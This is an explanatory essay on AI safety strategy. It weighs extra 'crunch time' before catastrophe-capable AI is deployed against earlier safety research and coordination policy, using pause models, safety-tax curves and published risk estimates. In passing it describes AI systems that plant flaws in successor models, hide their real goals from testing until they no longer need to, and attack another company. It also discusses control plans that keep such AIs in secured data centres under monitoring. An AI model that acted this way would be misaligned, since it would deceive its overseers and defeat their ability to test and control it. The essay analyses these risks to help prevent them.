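# Buying time before advanced AI: how extra crunch time compares with earlier safety research and coordination policy

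## What is crunch time, and what are the ways to prepare for it?

In AI safety, buying time means work that delays dangerous AI systems, or that lengthens the period in which people can study such a system before anyone uses it. That study period is usually called crunch time. This matters because AI companies are building steadily more capable systems, and nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that a system much more capable than its developers would do what they intend. With more time, a developer might find one, or at least discover that its system was unsafe. It might also waste the time, or fall behind a rival that did not wait.

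People who share this worry disagree about where to put their effort. For years the standard advice to technically minded newcomers was to research the control problem. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez wrote in 2022 that they had nearly always given this advice before they began to steer people towards buying time.

### The period before dangerous systems go into use

All these people are preparing for the arrival of transformative AI, which means AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. This would include a system that could do most of the research human scientists now do, but not a chatbot that helps people write letters faster. Safety researchers worry most about a system that can do AI research, because it could help build its own successor.

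In *Slowing AI* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman used the phrase "crunch time" for the time "shortly before critical models are deployed". A critical model is, roughly, one that could cause a catastrophe. "Shortly" could mean a few weeks, or a year or two in which governments and companies understood what was coming. Much of what Stein-Perlman hoped to do with extra time would need the longer period, since governments take months to respond and company leaders' attitudes do not change quickly.

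Cleo Nardo proposed a narrower definition in a 2025 thread on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Nardo defines early crunch time as the period from when a company finishes training the first model able to cause a catastrophe until it deploys that model internally, and expects about 90% of the safety work that matters to happen then.

Internal deployment begins when a company lets its own staff and software use a model for real work. This can happen long before a public release, which may never follow. Engineers would have the model write code and run experiments, perhaps with access to the computers on which the company trains its next models. A model with harmful aims could do damage before any customer used it, for instance by planting flaws in its successor. Nardo therefore treats the gap before internal deployment as the critical period for safety testing,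 and the gap before public release as less important.

In the thread, Nardo calls the dangerous model "ASL-4". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses to tie stricter safeguards to more capable systems. Nardo uses the label loosely, for AI that could cause a catastrophe if its developers were careless about deployment. The argument does not depend on Anthropic's tests for assigning levels, and a model from a company that has never used the scale could also start early crunch time.

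The two definitions differ in how long the time lasts and in who can use it. Before a critical model exists, legislators and researchers at universities and rival companies can all act. Once one company has the model, only people with access can work on it, and Nardo warns that they may be far fewer than the safety researchers now working across the field. They would, however, be able to study the real system.

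Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the phrase differently. In an interview that The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* rebroadcast, crunch time is the window in which AI could rapidly speed up its own development. Cotra thinks that the time between the automation of AI research and the arrival of uncontrollably powerful AI might be a year or less. Her window and Nardo's interval fall at different times. An AI system speeds up a company's research after the company has deployed it internally, so Cotra's window opens at about the time early crunch time closes. The broad sense of "crunch time", the period shortly before catastrophe-capable systems go into use, includes both if each more powerful generation counts as a new system to be careful with.

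### Research, coordination and time

Prosaic safety research uses ordinary machine-learning methods to study the safety of today's kind of AI systems, chiefly large language models, rather than first trying to work out a new theory of intelligent agents. In a typical project, researchers might instruct a language model to hide a flaw in the code it writes, then measure how often a second, more trusted model detects it. Other researchers build tools such as TransformerLens, a software library for examining the inner workings of language models. The models in these experiments could not cause the disaster that worries the researchers, so each experiment is a weak proxy for a test on a future dangerous system. Nardo thinks the experiments are still worth running, because the practice will save time later, when it is scarce.

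Coordination policy consists of the rules, agreements and institutions that let companies or states slow down together, share safety methods or check one another. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety evaluations on each other's models, which required the two rivals' consent but no law. Pacing AI development would be more demanding. On the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield discuss limiting the computing power that companies may use to make their models more capable, through legislation or voluntary agreement. They ask what should count as capabilities work, since nobody can enforce a limit on that work without being able to distinguish it from a company's other activities.

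The clearest recent proposal for buying time is *AI 2040: Plan A*, an essay that six writers published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the 2022 proposal. They want the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to take about a decade instead of the single year they now expect. Kokotajlo argues that this would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised a long interview with him, stress that the plan is a proposal, not a prediction that anyone will follow it.

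These kinds of work overlap. For example, a limit on computing power is a coordination policy that also buys time if it holds. They differ in what they add. Early research adds knowledge, tools and trained people. Buying time adds months. Coordination policy lets several parties act together, which they may do to gain months by all slowing down at once, or to make better use of the months they already have, as when one company gives another a working safety method.

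A company can also buy time without any agreement. If its nearest rival would need six months to catch up, it has six months of lead time, which it can burn by slowing down, usually to do safety work. Some of that time would go to the safety tax, the extra cost or delay of building a system safely instead of as fast as possible. Stein-Perlman notes in *Slowing AI* that a company can incur this tax on a critical model only once such a model exists.

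### A question from 2025

In the thread where Nardo set out the narrow definition, a reader asked how confident one could be that safety researchers would coordinate at crunch time, and that the work would not fall to the staff of a single company. The reader also asked how, personal fit aside, prosaic safety research done before crunch time compares with policy work that helps safety teams coordinate during it, or even extends it.

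Nardo was "not confident at all" about coordination, but gave reasons for some hope. Safety researchers at different companies tend to know one another and share goals, so they might cooperate where their employers would not. Companies also have more reason to share safety research than capabilities research, because most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on outsiders, while the company keeps the profits from a better model. A company therefore loses little by sharing a safety method, and it benefits if the method prevents an accident elsewhere that would lead to regulation of the whole industry.

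Nardo called buying more crunch time "great" but thought in 2025 that a general pause on AI, though an honourable goal, seemed infeasible under the conditions of the time. Nardo preferred pressing companies to do more safety work between training and deployment, and thought the right form for a pause was responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to safeguards for more capable models. Westover and Sheffield have since discussed how to define legal limits on capabilities work in detail, though a blog post about how to write a rule is weak evidence that a government will adopt it.

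Nardo also suggested that a company could lengthen crunch time by having one generation of its models do much of the safety work that the next generation needs before deployment. The large companies say they intend something similar. Cotra told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing part in the safety work as they improve. Nardo had no solution to one difficulty, which is that whatever makes a model better at safety research will probably make it better at capabilities research too.

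Nardo favoured more crunch time and had already defended present-day research, but never said how many months of present-day research a month of crunch time is worth, or how either compares with policy that improves coordination without adding time.

### Later or longer

The most useful part of the answer was Nardo's undeveloped remark that sharp takeoff is scarier than short timelines. A timeline is the time left until very powerful AI arrives. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and a sharp takeoff takes weeks or months instead of years. People would have a long time to study dangerous systems if powerful AI arrived soon but improved slowly, and almost none if it arrived late but improved very fast.

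"Buying time" can mean either delaying crunch time or lengthening it. Suppose a company would finish training the first catastrophe-capable model in January 2030 and deploy it internally that February. Holding back all AI development by a year would move both dates to 2031 and leave early crunch time, the period between them, at one month. Requiring an extra year of testing before internal deployment would leave the training date unchanged and lengthen early crunch time to thirteen months. Either way, the dangerous system would go into use in February 2031. The delay would give governments and the wider field longer to prepare, but researchers would spend the extra year working on weaker systems. The testing rule would let a smaller group spend that year working on the dangerous system itself, provided that no rival deployed a similar one in the meantime.

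Slowing AI now can even reduce how much the leading companies can slow down later. *Slowing AI* gives the example of a temporary ban on training runs that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a common measure of the computing used to train a model. Only the leading companies train models that large, so the others would catch up during the ban, and the leaders would reach crunch time with a smaller lead and less room to slow down. More expensive computing power would slow all companies about equally. A slower spread of ideas between companies would mostly hold back the followers, which would leave the leaders more room to stop later. Apart from this effect on leads, Stein-Perlman sees little conflict between slowing now and slowing later, because a government that has built the means to slow AI once will find it easier to do so again.

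Plan A would do some of both. Kokotajlo talks of delaying superintelligence, but the delay comes from lengthening the approach to it, and Larsen compares a takeoff lasting a decade with one lasting a year. If the plan worked, researchers would have very capable systems to study for many of the extra years.

### If nobody can tell when it starts

Another participant in the 2025 thread doubted that crunch time would have a clear beginning. The narrow definition assumes that a company trains a model, stops, and then deploys it. Companies may instead build systems out of several models and tools, and keep adding and replacing parts. For example, a company whose model writes code for its engineers might give it long-term memory in March and the means to run its own experiments in April, then switch to a slightly better model and let fifty copies work together in May. None of these steps would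 look like the deployment of the first dangerous system, and the staff might be trying dozens of other arrangements at the same time. If the combination had become capable of a catastrophe by June, they might not find out until autumn.

This objection seems right about a slow, continuous takeoff, and it seriously weakens the narrow definition, which needs two dates. The broad definition doesn't need dates, but it still needs a rough sense that advanced AI is near. In *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman concedes that many of the supposed differences between crunch time and earlier periods depend on whether the people involved realise they are in crunch time. If everyone mistakes it for an ordinary period, it will not prompt governments to negotiate or persuade a company to use up its lead.

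Uncertainty about whether crunch time has begun is most harmful to plans that wait for a signal. A company that means to save its lead for crunch time has to know when to start using it, and an agreement that takes effect when the first dangerous model appears may never take effect. The uncertainty matters much less for work that has to begin early anyway. Cotra's advice, as reported by her interviewer Wiblin, is to concentrate before crunch time on things that inherently take a long time. One example is serial research, whose steps must be done in order, so adding people cannot replace calendar time. Anyone unsure whether crunch time has begun has even more reason to start this research now.

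The reader's question to Nardo can also be asked without defining a boundary for crunch time: would an extra month with systems as capable as this year's lower the risk by more or less than an extra month with next year's? Lengthening crunch time then means moving more slowly through the whole range of capability that people suspect is dangerous. Measures that are always in force suit that aim better than measures triggered by an alarm. For example, a limit on the computing power used for capabilities work applies whether or not anybody has declared an emergency.

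A compulsory testing period for each new system would also apply without an alarm, which partly answers the objection. Even in a gradual takeoff, particular people decide on particular days to give a new model access to the company's code and computers, and a rule can cover those decisions even if nobody knows which one is critical. But a company that changes its systems daily cannot stop for a month at every change. Somebody would have to decide which changes are large enough to require testing, and a company in a hurry would have an incentive to describe its changes as small.

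## Why might a month near the end be worth more than a month now?

In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez described a situation in which extra time would be unusually valuable. A company is about to deploy a model that would later improve into transformative AI. A safety test shows that the model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the company slows down and warns its rivals. They gave six reasons to value the time between that warning and the eventual deployment, and said that four of them also apply to a delay years earlier.

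### Six reasons to prefer late time

A month's delay gives every safety researcher an extra month, not only those who caused the delay. The field grows each year, so it should be largest just before the end, when it should also understand the problem better. Extra calendar time also allows more serial research, which Larsen and colleagues thought could be the bottleneck.

The other two reasons apply only when AI is close to the dangerous level. Researchers could then use very capable AI assistants, and the authors found it plausible that a year of safety research with their help would be worth five to ten times as much as a year of research in 2022. Researchers would also know which architecture and training methods the dangerous system uses. People who prepared in 2016 for game-playing systems trained by trial and error had to adjust when language models became the most advanced systems,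 and people who now prepare for language models may have to adjust again.

An early delay lacks both of these advantages. If companies publish fewer of their methods, or some capabilities researchers change careers, and AI arrives a year later as a result, safety researchers spend much of the added time with weaker assistants and less idea of the final design. They still benefit from the growth of the field. If transformative AI arrives in 2031 instead of 2030, the field gains a year of work at its 2030 size.

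This argument holds only if the field grows with time rather than with AI progress. Some people join because they can see AI becoming more capable, and a halt in progress might keep them away. The effect of a halt on understanding is also unclear, since researchers learn partly by thinking for longer and partly by watching stronger models fail. Larsen and colleagues also caution that people who leave research to buy time add nothing to the field's understanding while they are away.

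Governments and companies may also be more aware of the risk near the end, and it may be clearer which strategies make sense, according to Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI*. The same list includes reasons time near the end might be less valuable. More people would be trying to influence AI, so any one person's effort might matter less, and the world might be changing too fast for careful work. Stein-Perlman concludes that, roughly speaking, crunch time is more valuable than the time before it, but that the size of the difference is unclear even for particular goals.

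### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the field's output grows by 20% a year, and that three years from now AI assistants also triple what each researcher gets done. A month of the field's work at that point would equal 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 3, or about 5.2 months of its work today. The result depends heavily on these assumptions.

| Assumption about a month three years from now | Value in months of today's work |
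|---|---|
| Field grows 20% a year, AI triples output | 5.2 |
| Same growth, no help from AI | 1.7 |
| Same growth, AI multiplies output by five | 8.6 |
| As in the first row, but quadrupling effort only doubles progress | 2.3 |
| As in the first row, but only a tenth of the field has the AI, and nobody uses the others' results | 0.5 |

An early delay is also worth roughly 1.7, because it still benefits from the field's growth but loses most of the help from AI. Nearly all the advantage of late time in this calculation therefore comes from AI assistance, and researchers still dispute how much AI speeds up their work.

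The fourth row accounts for progress growing more slowly than effort, partly because some research has to be done in sequence. It uses a square-root rule from the economist Li Gan, who assumes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that four times as much computing power only doubles the speed of AI research. Nobody knows whether the same rule fits safety researchers and their assistants, but something like it probably does.

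The last row covers Cleo Nardo's worry that only a few people would have access to the first dangerous system. If a tenth of the field works with the new AI and everyone else's work never reaches the company, the late month is worth half an ordinary month today. If the company can use the outsiders' results, the value rises to about 2.1 months. Whether a company shares and accepts safety work could matter as much as how good its AI assistants are.

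None of the rows accounts for how relevant an experiment is to the real system. One experiment on that system might be worth many on weak proxies, which would raise the value of late time. However, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, argued that the most promising safety work is theoretical, and that computing power is useless for it and will remain so for decades. On that view, AI assistants and knowledge of the current architecture don't help much, and a month near the end has little advantage except that more people are working in the field by then. The commenter wanted a complete stop to AI research rather than a well-timed pause.

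### Progress can rebound after an early pause

A pause on training larger models would not necessarily stop companies from buying chips or planning what to do afterward. When the pause ended, progress might partly return to its old trend. Powerful AI would arrive later than without the pause, but the last stretch of development would go faster, so crunch time could be shorter.

Gan's model can be used to estimate the size of this effect. It follows a company from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project's judgment rather than from data. The company's computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so its research capacity doubles every twelve months.

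In suitable units, the whole climb requires 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83, of research. A company that first pauses for a year starts the climb with twice the capacity, so the time T that it needs satisfies

2 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 1.83.

This gives a T of about 11.2 months. The year-long pause postpones the end by only about five months, and it shortens the time people have to study increasingly capable systems by nearly seven months.

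A late pause loses much less. Gan's company reaches the midpoint of the capability scale after about 15 months, roughly three months before the end. If it pauses there for a year, it then needs about a month and a half to finish, so the pause delays the end by ten to eleven months. These delays follow from the paper's equations, though Gan does not report them. They depend heavily on the assumption that computing power keeps growing during a pause, but chipmakers might invest less if their largest customers could not train bigger models.

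The rebound also depends on the rules that apply afterwards. Gan shows that a company starting a year late could follow the original 18-month schedule exactly while using an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of the usual half. A regulator that held the company to an eighth would keep the full year's delay, and the company could put the freed computing power into safety work. Limiting the supply of chips could also prevent a rebound. Another commenter on *AI 2040* preferred chip limits to the plan's emphasis on suppressing algorithmic progress, and guessed that they would buy 15 to 30 years in many cases.

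### Spending a lead too early, or too late

A company that uses up its lead by slowing down this year won't have that lead to use near the end. The temporary cap on training runs described in the last section would also shrink the leaders' lead. Anyone who expects time near the end to be worth several times as much as time now should be reluctant to use up a lead now.

Waiting can also use up a lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a rival country that starts six months behind and at first gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, not six, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But if both countries pause for 24 months while their stocks of chips keep growing, a follower that then secretly resumed would need only 5.74 months. The capability gap would be unchanged, but the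 leader would have less than half as long to respond. A long pause that begins early may therefore leave little warning time for the months that matter most.

Saving the entire slowdown for the end can be dangerous if the rival keeps racing. Gan tests two rules that mostly slow the leader late in its climb. One caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, and the other makes the company do its research with older models. In Gan's example, both rules make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but make a catastrophe more likely overall, because the rival can catch up when both countries have highly capable systems. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research spreads the delay more evenly. These results come from a scenario with assumed leads, and real leads may be shorter or longer.

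### Work that takes calendar time

Some preparations take longer than any crunch time is likely to last. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates that the technology for monitoring what rival countries do in their data centres would take one to two years to get ready. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed that an industry consortium set up hardware testbeds and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, in which outsiders could check how the owner uses its chips. Under Plan A, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029 and pause six years later, in 2035.

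Suppose the monitoring equipment takes two years to develop and crunch time lasts one. If engineers start when crunch time starts, they finish a year too late, and a larger budget may not speed them up much. Governments could lengthen crunch time by a year, or the engineers could start a year sooner. For a project like this, starting a month earlier is worth exactly as much as adding a month at the end, and starting earlier doesn't require anyone to give up a lead. Passing new laws and training inspectors or researchers are similar, since legislators need time to agree and students need time to learn.

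This is a strong argument for early work but a weaker one for early delay. If governments banned large training runs next year, the ban would allow another year of work on the verifiable data centre only if somebody was already building it or started because of the ban.

### The safety tax curve

The arguments so far treat "the end" as a single period. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt instead asks how much safety work a technology needs at each level of capability. The safety tax is the ratio of the safety spending needed by that level to the capability spending so far. If developers have spent $100 million on making a technology more capable, and they need to have spent $10 million on safety for it to be safe at that level, the tax is 10%.

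Engineers have solved some safety problems almost once and for all. Error-correcting codes, for example, protect signals with a small, permanent overhead. Other problems, such as computer security, keep needing new work as the technology changes. Most technologies involve both kinds. Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to start near zero, because a weak technology needs little protection. The tax then usually rises to a peak, because developers need resources both for safety measures and for the research to find out what those measures should be. Once the technology is mature and nobody has anything important left to discover about it, the tax settles at the level needed to run it safely. The curve could also have several peaks, or none if researchers finish the safety work early.

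Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the peak probably matters most for whether companies and governments can coordinate to meet the safety tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives. In an invented example, a company has spent 100 units on capability and 10 on safety, which has met the required tax of 10%. Its next model brings capability spending to 110, and the required tax jumps to 50%. The company now needs 55 units of safety work and has 10. If it can do 10 units a month, it has to put everything into safety for four and a half months before it can safely continue.

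A pause before the jump, when the company had already done enough safety work, would have added little unless the company used the time to prepare for the jump. The curve counts all the safety work done so far, so doing 45 extra units before the jump would have made the later pause unnecessary. It is hard to know whether the company could have done that work so early. Cotton-Barratt notes that some kinds of safety work may not be possible until AI reaches a certain level, and that other kinds need time for people to think things through. Extra time late is more useful for the first kind, while the second kind benefits from an early start.

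Nobody has measured this curve for AI, and estimates of the safety work needed for a given level of risk could differ enormously. Cotton-Barratt expects the amount needed to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, the peak may come after the early crunch time Nardo describes, because a model might be able to cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. A company that used its whole lead on the first dangerous model might have none left at the peak.

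### Where to place a pause

Plan A would put the long pause just below the capability level at which Cotton-Barratt expects the peak. The two governments would stop development in the mid-2030s, once AIs are about as able as the best human experts. The plan relies mainly on control, which means keeping the AIs in secured data centres and monitoring them, and it does not assume they are trustworthy. Astral Codex Ten explains that control could work at this level with enough care but would fail against superintelligence. During the pause, a very large number of the AIs would work on how to make more capable systems safe.

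A similar argument applies to a responsible company that has no treaty and is one to twelve months ahead of its nearest rival. By default, it should pause once its AIs are generally capable enough to take over both AI research and the continuing safety work, even if they can't yet be trusted to do it. The company would use the pause to make them trustworthy.

If the company stops before this point, its AIs can do less of the safety work, so each month of its lead achieves less. It also uses up time while the danger is probably still fairly low, if its control measures are good. If it stops after this point, the danger is greater, and smarter AIs may not help much because people would have to check their research and could not do so any faster. The company should therefore use most of its lead at this point but keep some back, because the AIs that take over will also need time to proceed carefully.

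The default depends on conditions that may not hold. A company should consider stopping sooner if its control measures seem likely to fail first, although one with a short lead might accept some extra risk early on to keep more time for later. A company with a long lead has enough time to stop twice. If security is so poor that the rival advances mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, the leader loses very little of its lead by slowing down, because the rival slows down too. The leader might then match the rival's pace throughout, without a distinct pause.

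In other cases the company should go further before it stops. It might be able to control smarter AIs reliably, and its research might be limited by the AIs' ability rather than by human checking. It might trust its method for preventing scheming (an AI hiding its real aims from its developers) to work on more capable systems too. Or it might be pursuing a different goal, such as enhancing human intelligence, that requires more capable AI. A safety team that cannot stop its company's training may also do best to save its main effort for when AI can help most.

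The case for a late pause depends on how much more valuable late research is and how much danger comes before the pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan compares pauses of equal length in which the company devotes the same share of its computing power to safety. Research during a later pause may be more productive, and its results have less time to become obsolete. But knowledge from an early pause protects every stage that follows, including those before a late pause would begin. If safety research were equally productive at all times and its results never went out of date, the early pause would be better.

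Gan calibrates the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* by assuming that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which takes about the last three months at full speed. If that is roughly right, a pause that starts only then still covers most of the danger. The assumption favors a late pause, and Gan does not present it as an estimate.

A company would also have to recognise the right moment, which is hard because AI abilities develop unevenly. AIs might become excellent at writing code and running experiments long before they were good at the conceptual parts of safety research, where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones. By the time they could take over the safety work, they might already have sped up capability research so much that a rival with similar tools could close a gap of several months in a few weeks.

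## How much would more time lower the risk?

Extra time lowers the risk only if people can use it to improve safety. We can picture how well they do this as a curve, with the number of years available before someone uses an AI system capable of taking over on the horizontal axis and the chance of success on the vertical axis. Success means that people avoid a takeover and keep control of their future. The slope of the curve is the value of extra time. If the chance of success were 50% with four years and 53% with five, the fifth year would add three percentage points.

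Nobody can measure how the chance of success changes with the years of lead used during takeoff, because the world will go through the transition only once. People have published guesses at a few points on this curve, with their reasons. One advocate of Plan A wrote on LessWrong that the curve is what matters in the dispute over how long to slow down. The advocate and some colleagues were trying to survey the thinkers they most respected on the question, but do not appear to have published any results by October 2026.

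### Easy, intermediate and very hard

How much extra time lowers the risk depends on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to build an AI that pursues the goals its developers intend. If alignment is easy, a company that tests its models and fixes the problems it finds will probably succeed in one year, and ten years would mostly help a company that would otherwise have skipped the tests. If alignment is of intermediate difficulty, researchers can solve it with methods they have or can soon invent, but each step takes time, so every extra year lowers the risk a lot. If it is very hard, present methods don't address the main problem, and years of work may change little until somebody finds a different approach.

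The numbers below are invented to show the three shapes.

| How hard alignment is | Success with 1 year | With 10 years | With 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| Intermediate | 25% | 75% | 85% |
| Very hard | 2% | 5% | 30% |

Nobody knows which row is true, so each person has to estimate the value of more time by averaging over the rows, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose an optimist gives an 80% chance to "easy" and 10% to each of the others, while a pessimist gives 80% to "very hard" and 10% to each of the others. Although they expect opposite outcomes, going from one year to ten raises their estimated chance of success by almost the same amount, 8.5 points for the optimist and 7.8 for the pessimist. For someone who gives 60% to "intermediate" and 20% to each of the others, the increase is 31 points.

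The optimist and the pessimist differ over the value of longer delays. Extending the delay from ten years to thirty adds about 4 points for the optimist and 21 for the pessimist. This is why people who think alignment is very hard often ask for decades and have little interest in a pause of a few months. They could agree with everyone else about how research works and still want a different policy.

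Longer delays may not keep lowering the overall risk. In Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, Scott Alexander expects the danger from AI to fall as people delay it, while the accumulated risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, grows. He thinks the two will become equal after decades, not centuries. Progress can also rebound after a long freeze, as it can after a short pause. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan thought a freeze lasting decades could plausibly do more harm than good if chip factories kept growing during it.

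### Why months may be too few

Daniel Kokotajlo's view comes closest to the intermediate row, though with a slow start. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised, he thought that aligning a superintelligence would probably take more than a year. He was not sure that even a decade would be enough, and thought it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. His hope depends on AIs that are as good as human researchers, really are aligned, and can run in enormous numbers at a hundred times human speed. He found it plausible that such AIs could finish the work in a few years.

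The interviewer asked him why companies couldn't keep fixing problems as they appear, since OpenAI would learn from its agents' July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face and make a repeat less likely.

Kokotajlo's main answer was that some failures stay hidden. A capable AI with the wrong goals might realise this and hide them until it no longer needed to. Developers can learn quickly from failures they can see, but they have no reliable test for this one, and discovering it by experience could be fatal.

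He also expects delays to add up. Between today's systems and superintelligence there may be several changes in how AI works, each with many training runs. At some of these points a careful developer would have to stop, reassess and perhaps restart a run with a different design. As an invented example, four halts of four months each would take sixteen months, longer than most estimates of a leading company's lead. The safety tax would add further delay if an aligned model needs more computing power than an unaligned one, because its training run would take longer however much money the developer has.

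The objection still has some force, because companies can do a good deal about visible failures in a few months. If most failures were visible, the situation would be much closer to the easy row. Much of the disagreement about the value of more time depends on whether AIs will hide their aims well enough to defeat testing, which is an empirical question.

### People who expect alignment to be very hard

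In the thread on the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter suggested that people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. On that view, a decade of research by the same people with the same methods would not help much. The commenter wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent and leave the remaining questions to them. One of the plan's writers replied that raising the whole population's intelligence by the amount under discussion would be almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely even within 60. If both are right, extra time would lower the risk only a little for two generations or more.

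The commenter who wanted a complete stop to AI research estimated a 98% chance of extinction, or of people losing any real control over the future, if the large AI companies carry on roughly as they have. This commenter valued extra time mainly because somebody might come up with a miracle, but could not guess what it would be. On that view, any delay is welcome, though no particular length of delay would be enough.

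Others have argued for a long halt without being sure that alignment is this hard. One proposal for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence argues that governments should prepare for a long halt in case they need one, because the difficulty is so uncertain. A reader objected that the paper blurs the difference between needing to halt for decades and possibly needing to. The difference matters for the curve because someone who thinks a long halt may be needed can accept a treaty that allows for thirty years and hope to end it after five. Someone who is sure of the very hard row would regard ending it after five as a disaster.

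At the other end, one writer on AI strategy has argued that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows in size or influence. A person can believe this and still value extra time highly, because extra time could raise that chance considerably.

Critics of *AI 2040* also disagree about what the risk depends on. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, questions the assumption that the speed of an intelligence explosion is a major cause of risk, and suggests that the risk depends on how much people know about aligning AI. If so, a slow decade in which few people study alignment would lower the risk very little, and a fast year full of good research might lower it more. But speed may also matter in itself, because many plans use weaker, trusted AIs to monitor stronger ones, and a jump in capabilities would leave the weaker AIs too far behind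 to do this. If both speed and knowledge matter, a slow year of intensive alignment research is best.

### The estimates people have published

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave the widest range of estimates. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, each needing less political will and leaving less time for safety work than the one before. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and gives ten years. In Plan B the United States government secures one to three years. In Plan C a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D a small team inside a company does the work with limited computing power, and Plan E has even less support. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

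Time can't account for all 68 points of that difference, because governments that could agree on Plan A would also take the danger seriously, spend more on safety and guard their systems better. The figures are therefore better evidence for the value of political will, which brings time with it, than for the value of an extra year given to people who would behave exactly as they do now.

Kokotajlo's estimates are higher but show a similar gap. Rodriguez and Cox report that he put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A's decade, and thought it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions. That is a gap of at least 35 points, although the two estimates describe slightly different events. For a lead of one to twelve months, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of the technical plan that accompanies *AI 2040*, calls takeover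 by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome, even if the leading company is responsible and uses its lead well.

A much flatter set of estimates comes from a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. The thread asked how the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI varies with the date at which AGI arrives. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. One forecaster gave these figures some years ago:

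| When AGI arrives | Chance that it arrives then | Risk of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

The forecaster divided the chance of success, about 50% overall, into three parts. In the first 10 percentage points, alignment turns out not to be very hard and ordinary safety efforts are enough, so the date matters little. In another 20 points, people solve alignment mainly through hard technical work, probably with help from weaker AIs, and the forecaster thought a later date would help most here. The last 20 points also require governments or companies to slow AI development, so that researchers have a long time to work with systems that are useful but not yet too dangerous. The forecaster was unsure whether a later date would help in this case, because it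 might bring more accidents that serve as warnings but might also bring leaders who care less about safety. The forecaster concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount."

Using the middle of each period, the risk falls by about two-thirds of a percentage point per year between 2027 and 2035, and by a third of a point per year from 2035 to 2050. Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's figures imply a much steeper fall. One reason is that the table is about when AGI arrives, while their figures are about how long people have with dangerous or nearly dangerous systems. The table also doesn't show the effect of delaying AI. If AGI comes after 2060, it will probably be because it was harder to build than people expected, and perhaps because it works differently from today's systems. That is a different situation from one in which a government delays today's kind of AI until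 2060.

The same caution applies to a February 2026 survey of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median 25% chance, and a mean of 34%, that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. People who expected AGI sooner tended to think the risk higher, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

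That effect is small, and it may not be an effect of time. Someone who is gloomy about AI in general might give both an early date and a high risk. The sample is also narrow. A commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views. Still, the answers show that the group has no common view of the danger, even though most of its members expect AGI within ten years (73% gave it at least an even chance by 2035). They probably have very different curves in mind.

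### Less time can mean more influence for each person

A longer timeline can be safer for the world but make one person's work matter less. Researchers use the term "leverage" for how much good a given person or sum of money can do if AI arrives at a certain time. Two researchers compared leverage in worlds where AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Later dates have several advantages. The effective altruism community, which funds much of the safety field, has grown by roughly 10–25% a year, and the researchers thought similar growth for another 10 to 20 years was not implausible. At those rates, its resources in 2035 would be about two to six times what they were in 2027, and in 2045 about six to 56 times. It would also have more experienced people and more time to start organisations that can use large sums well. Takeoff is probably slower on longer timelines, leaving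 more time to work with AIs of roughly human ability.

But everyone else would also have longer to prepare. Governments and large philanthropists will be doing more by then, so the best opportunities may be gone, and if the risk is lower, there is less left to remove. Safety researchers also have influence now because they know the people who run the leading AI companies, and they might lose it if a government took over development or China took the lead. The researchers added that today's AIs might be unusually safe because they learn human values from human text. AI that arrives soon will probably be of this kind.

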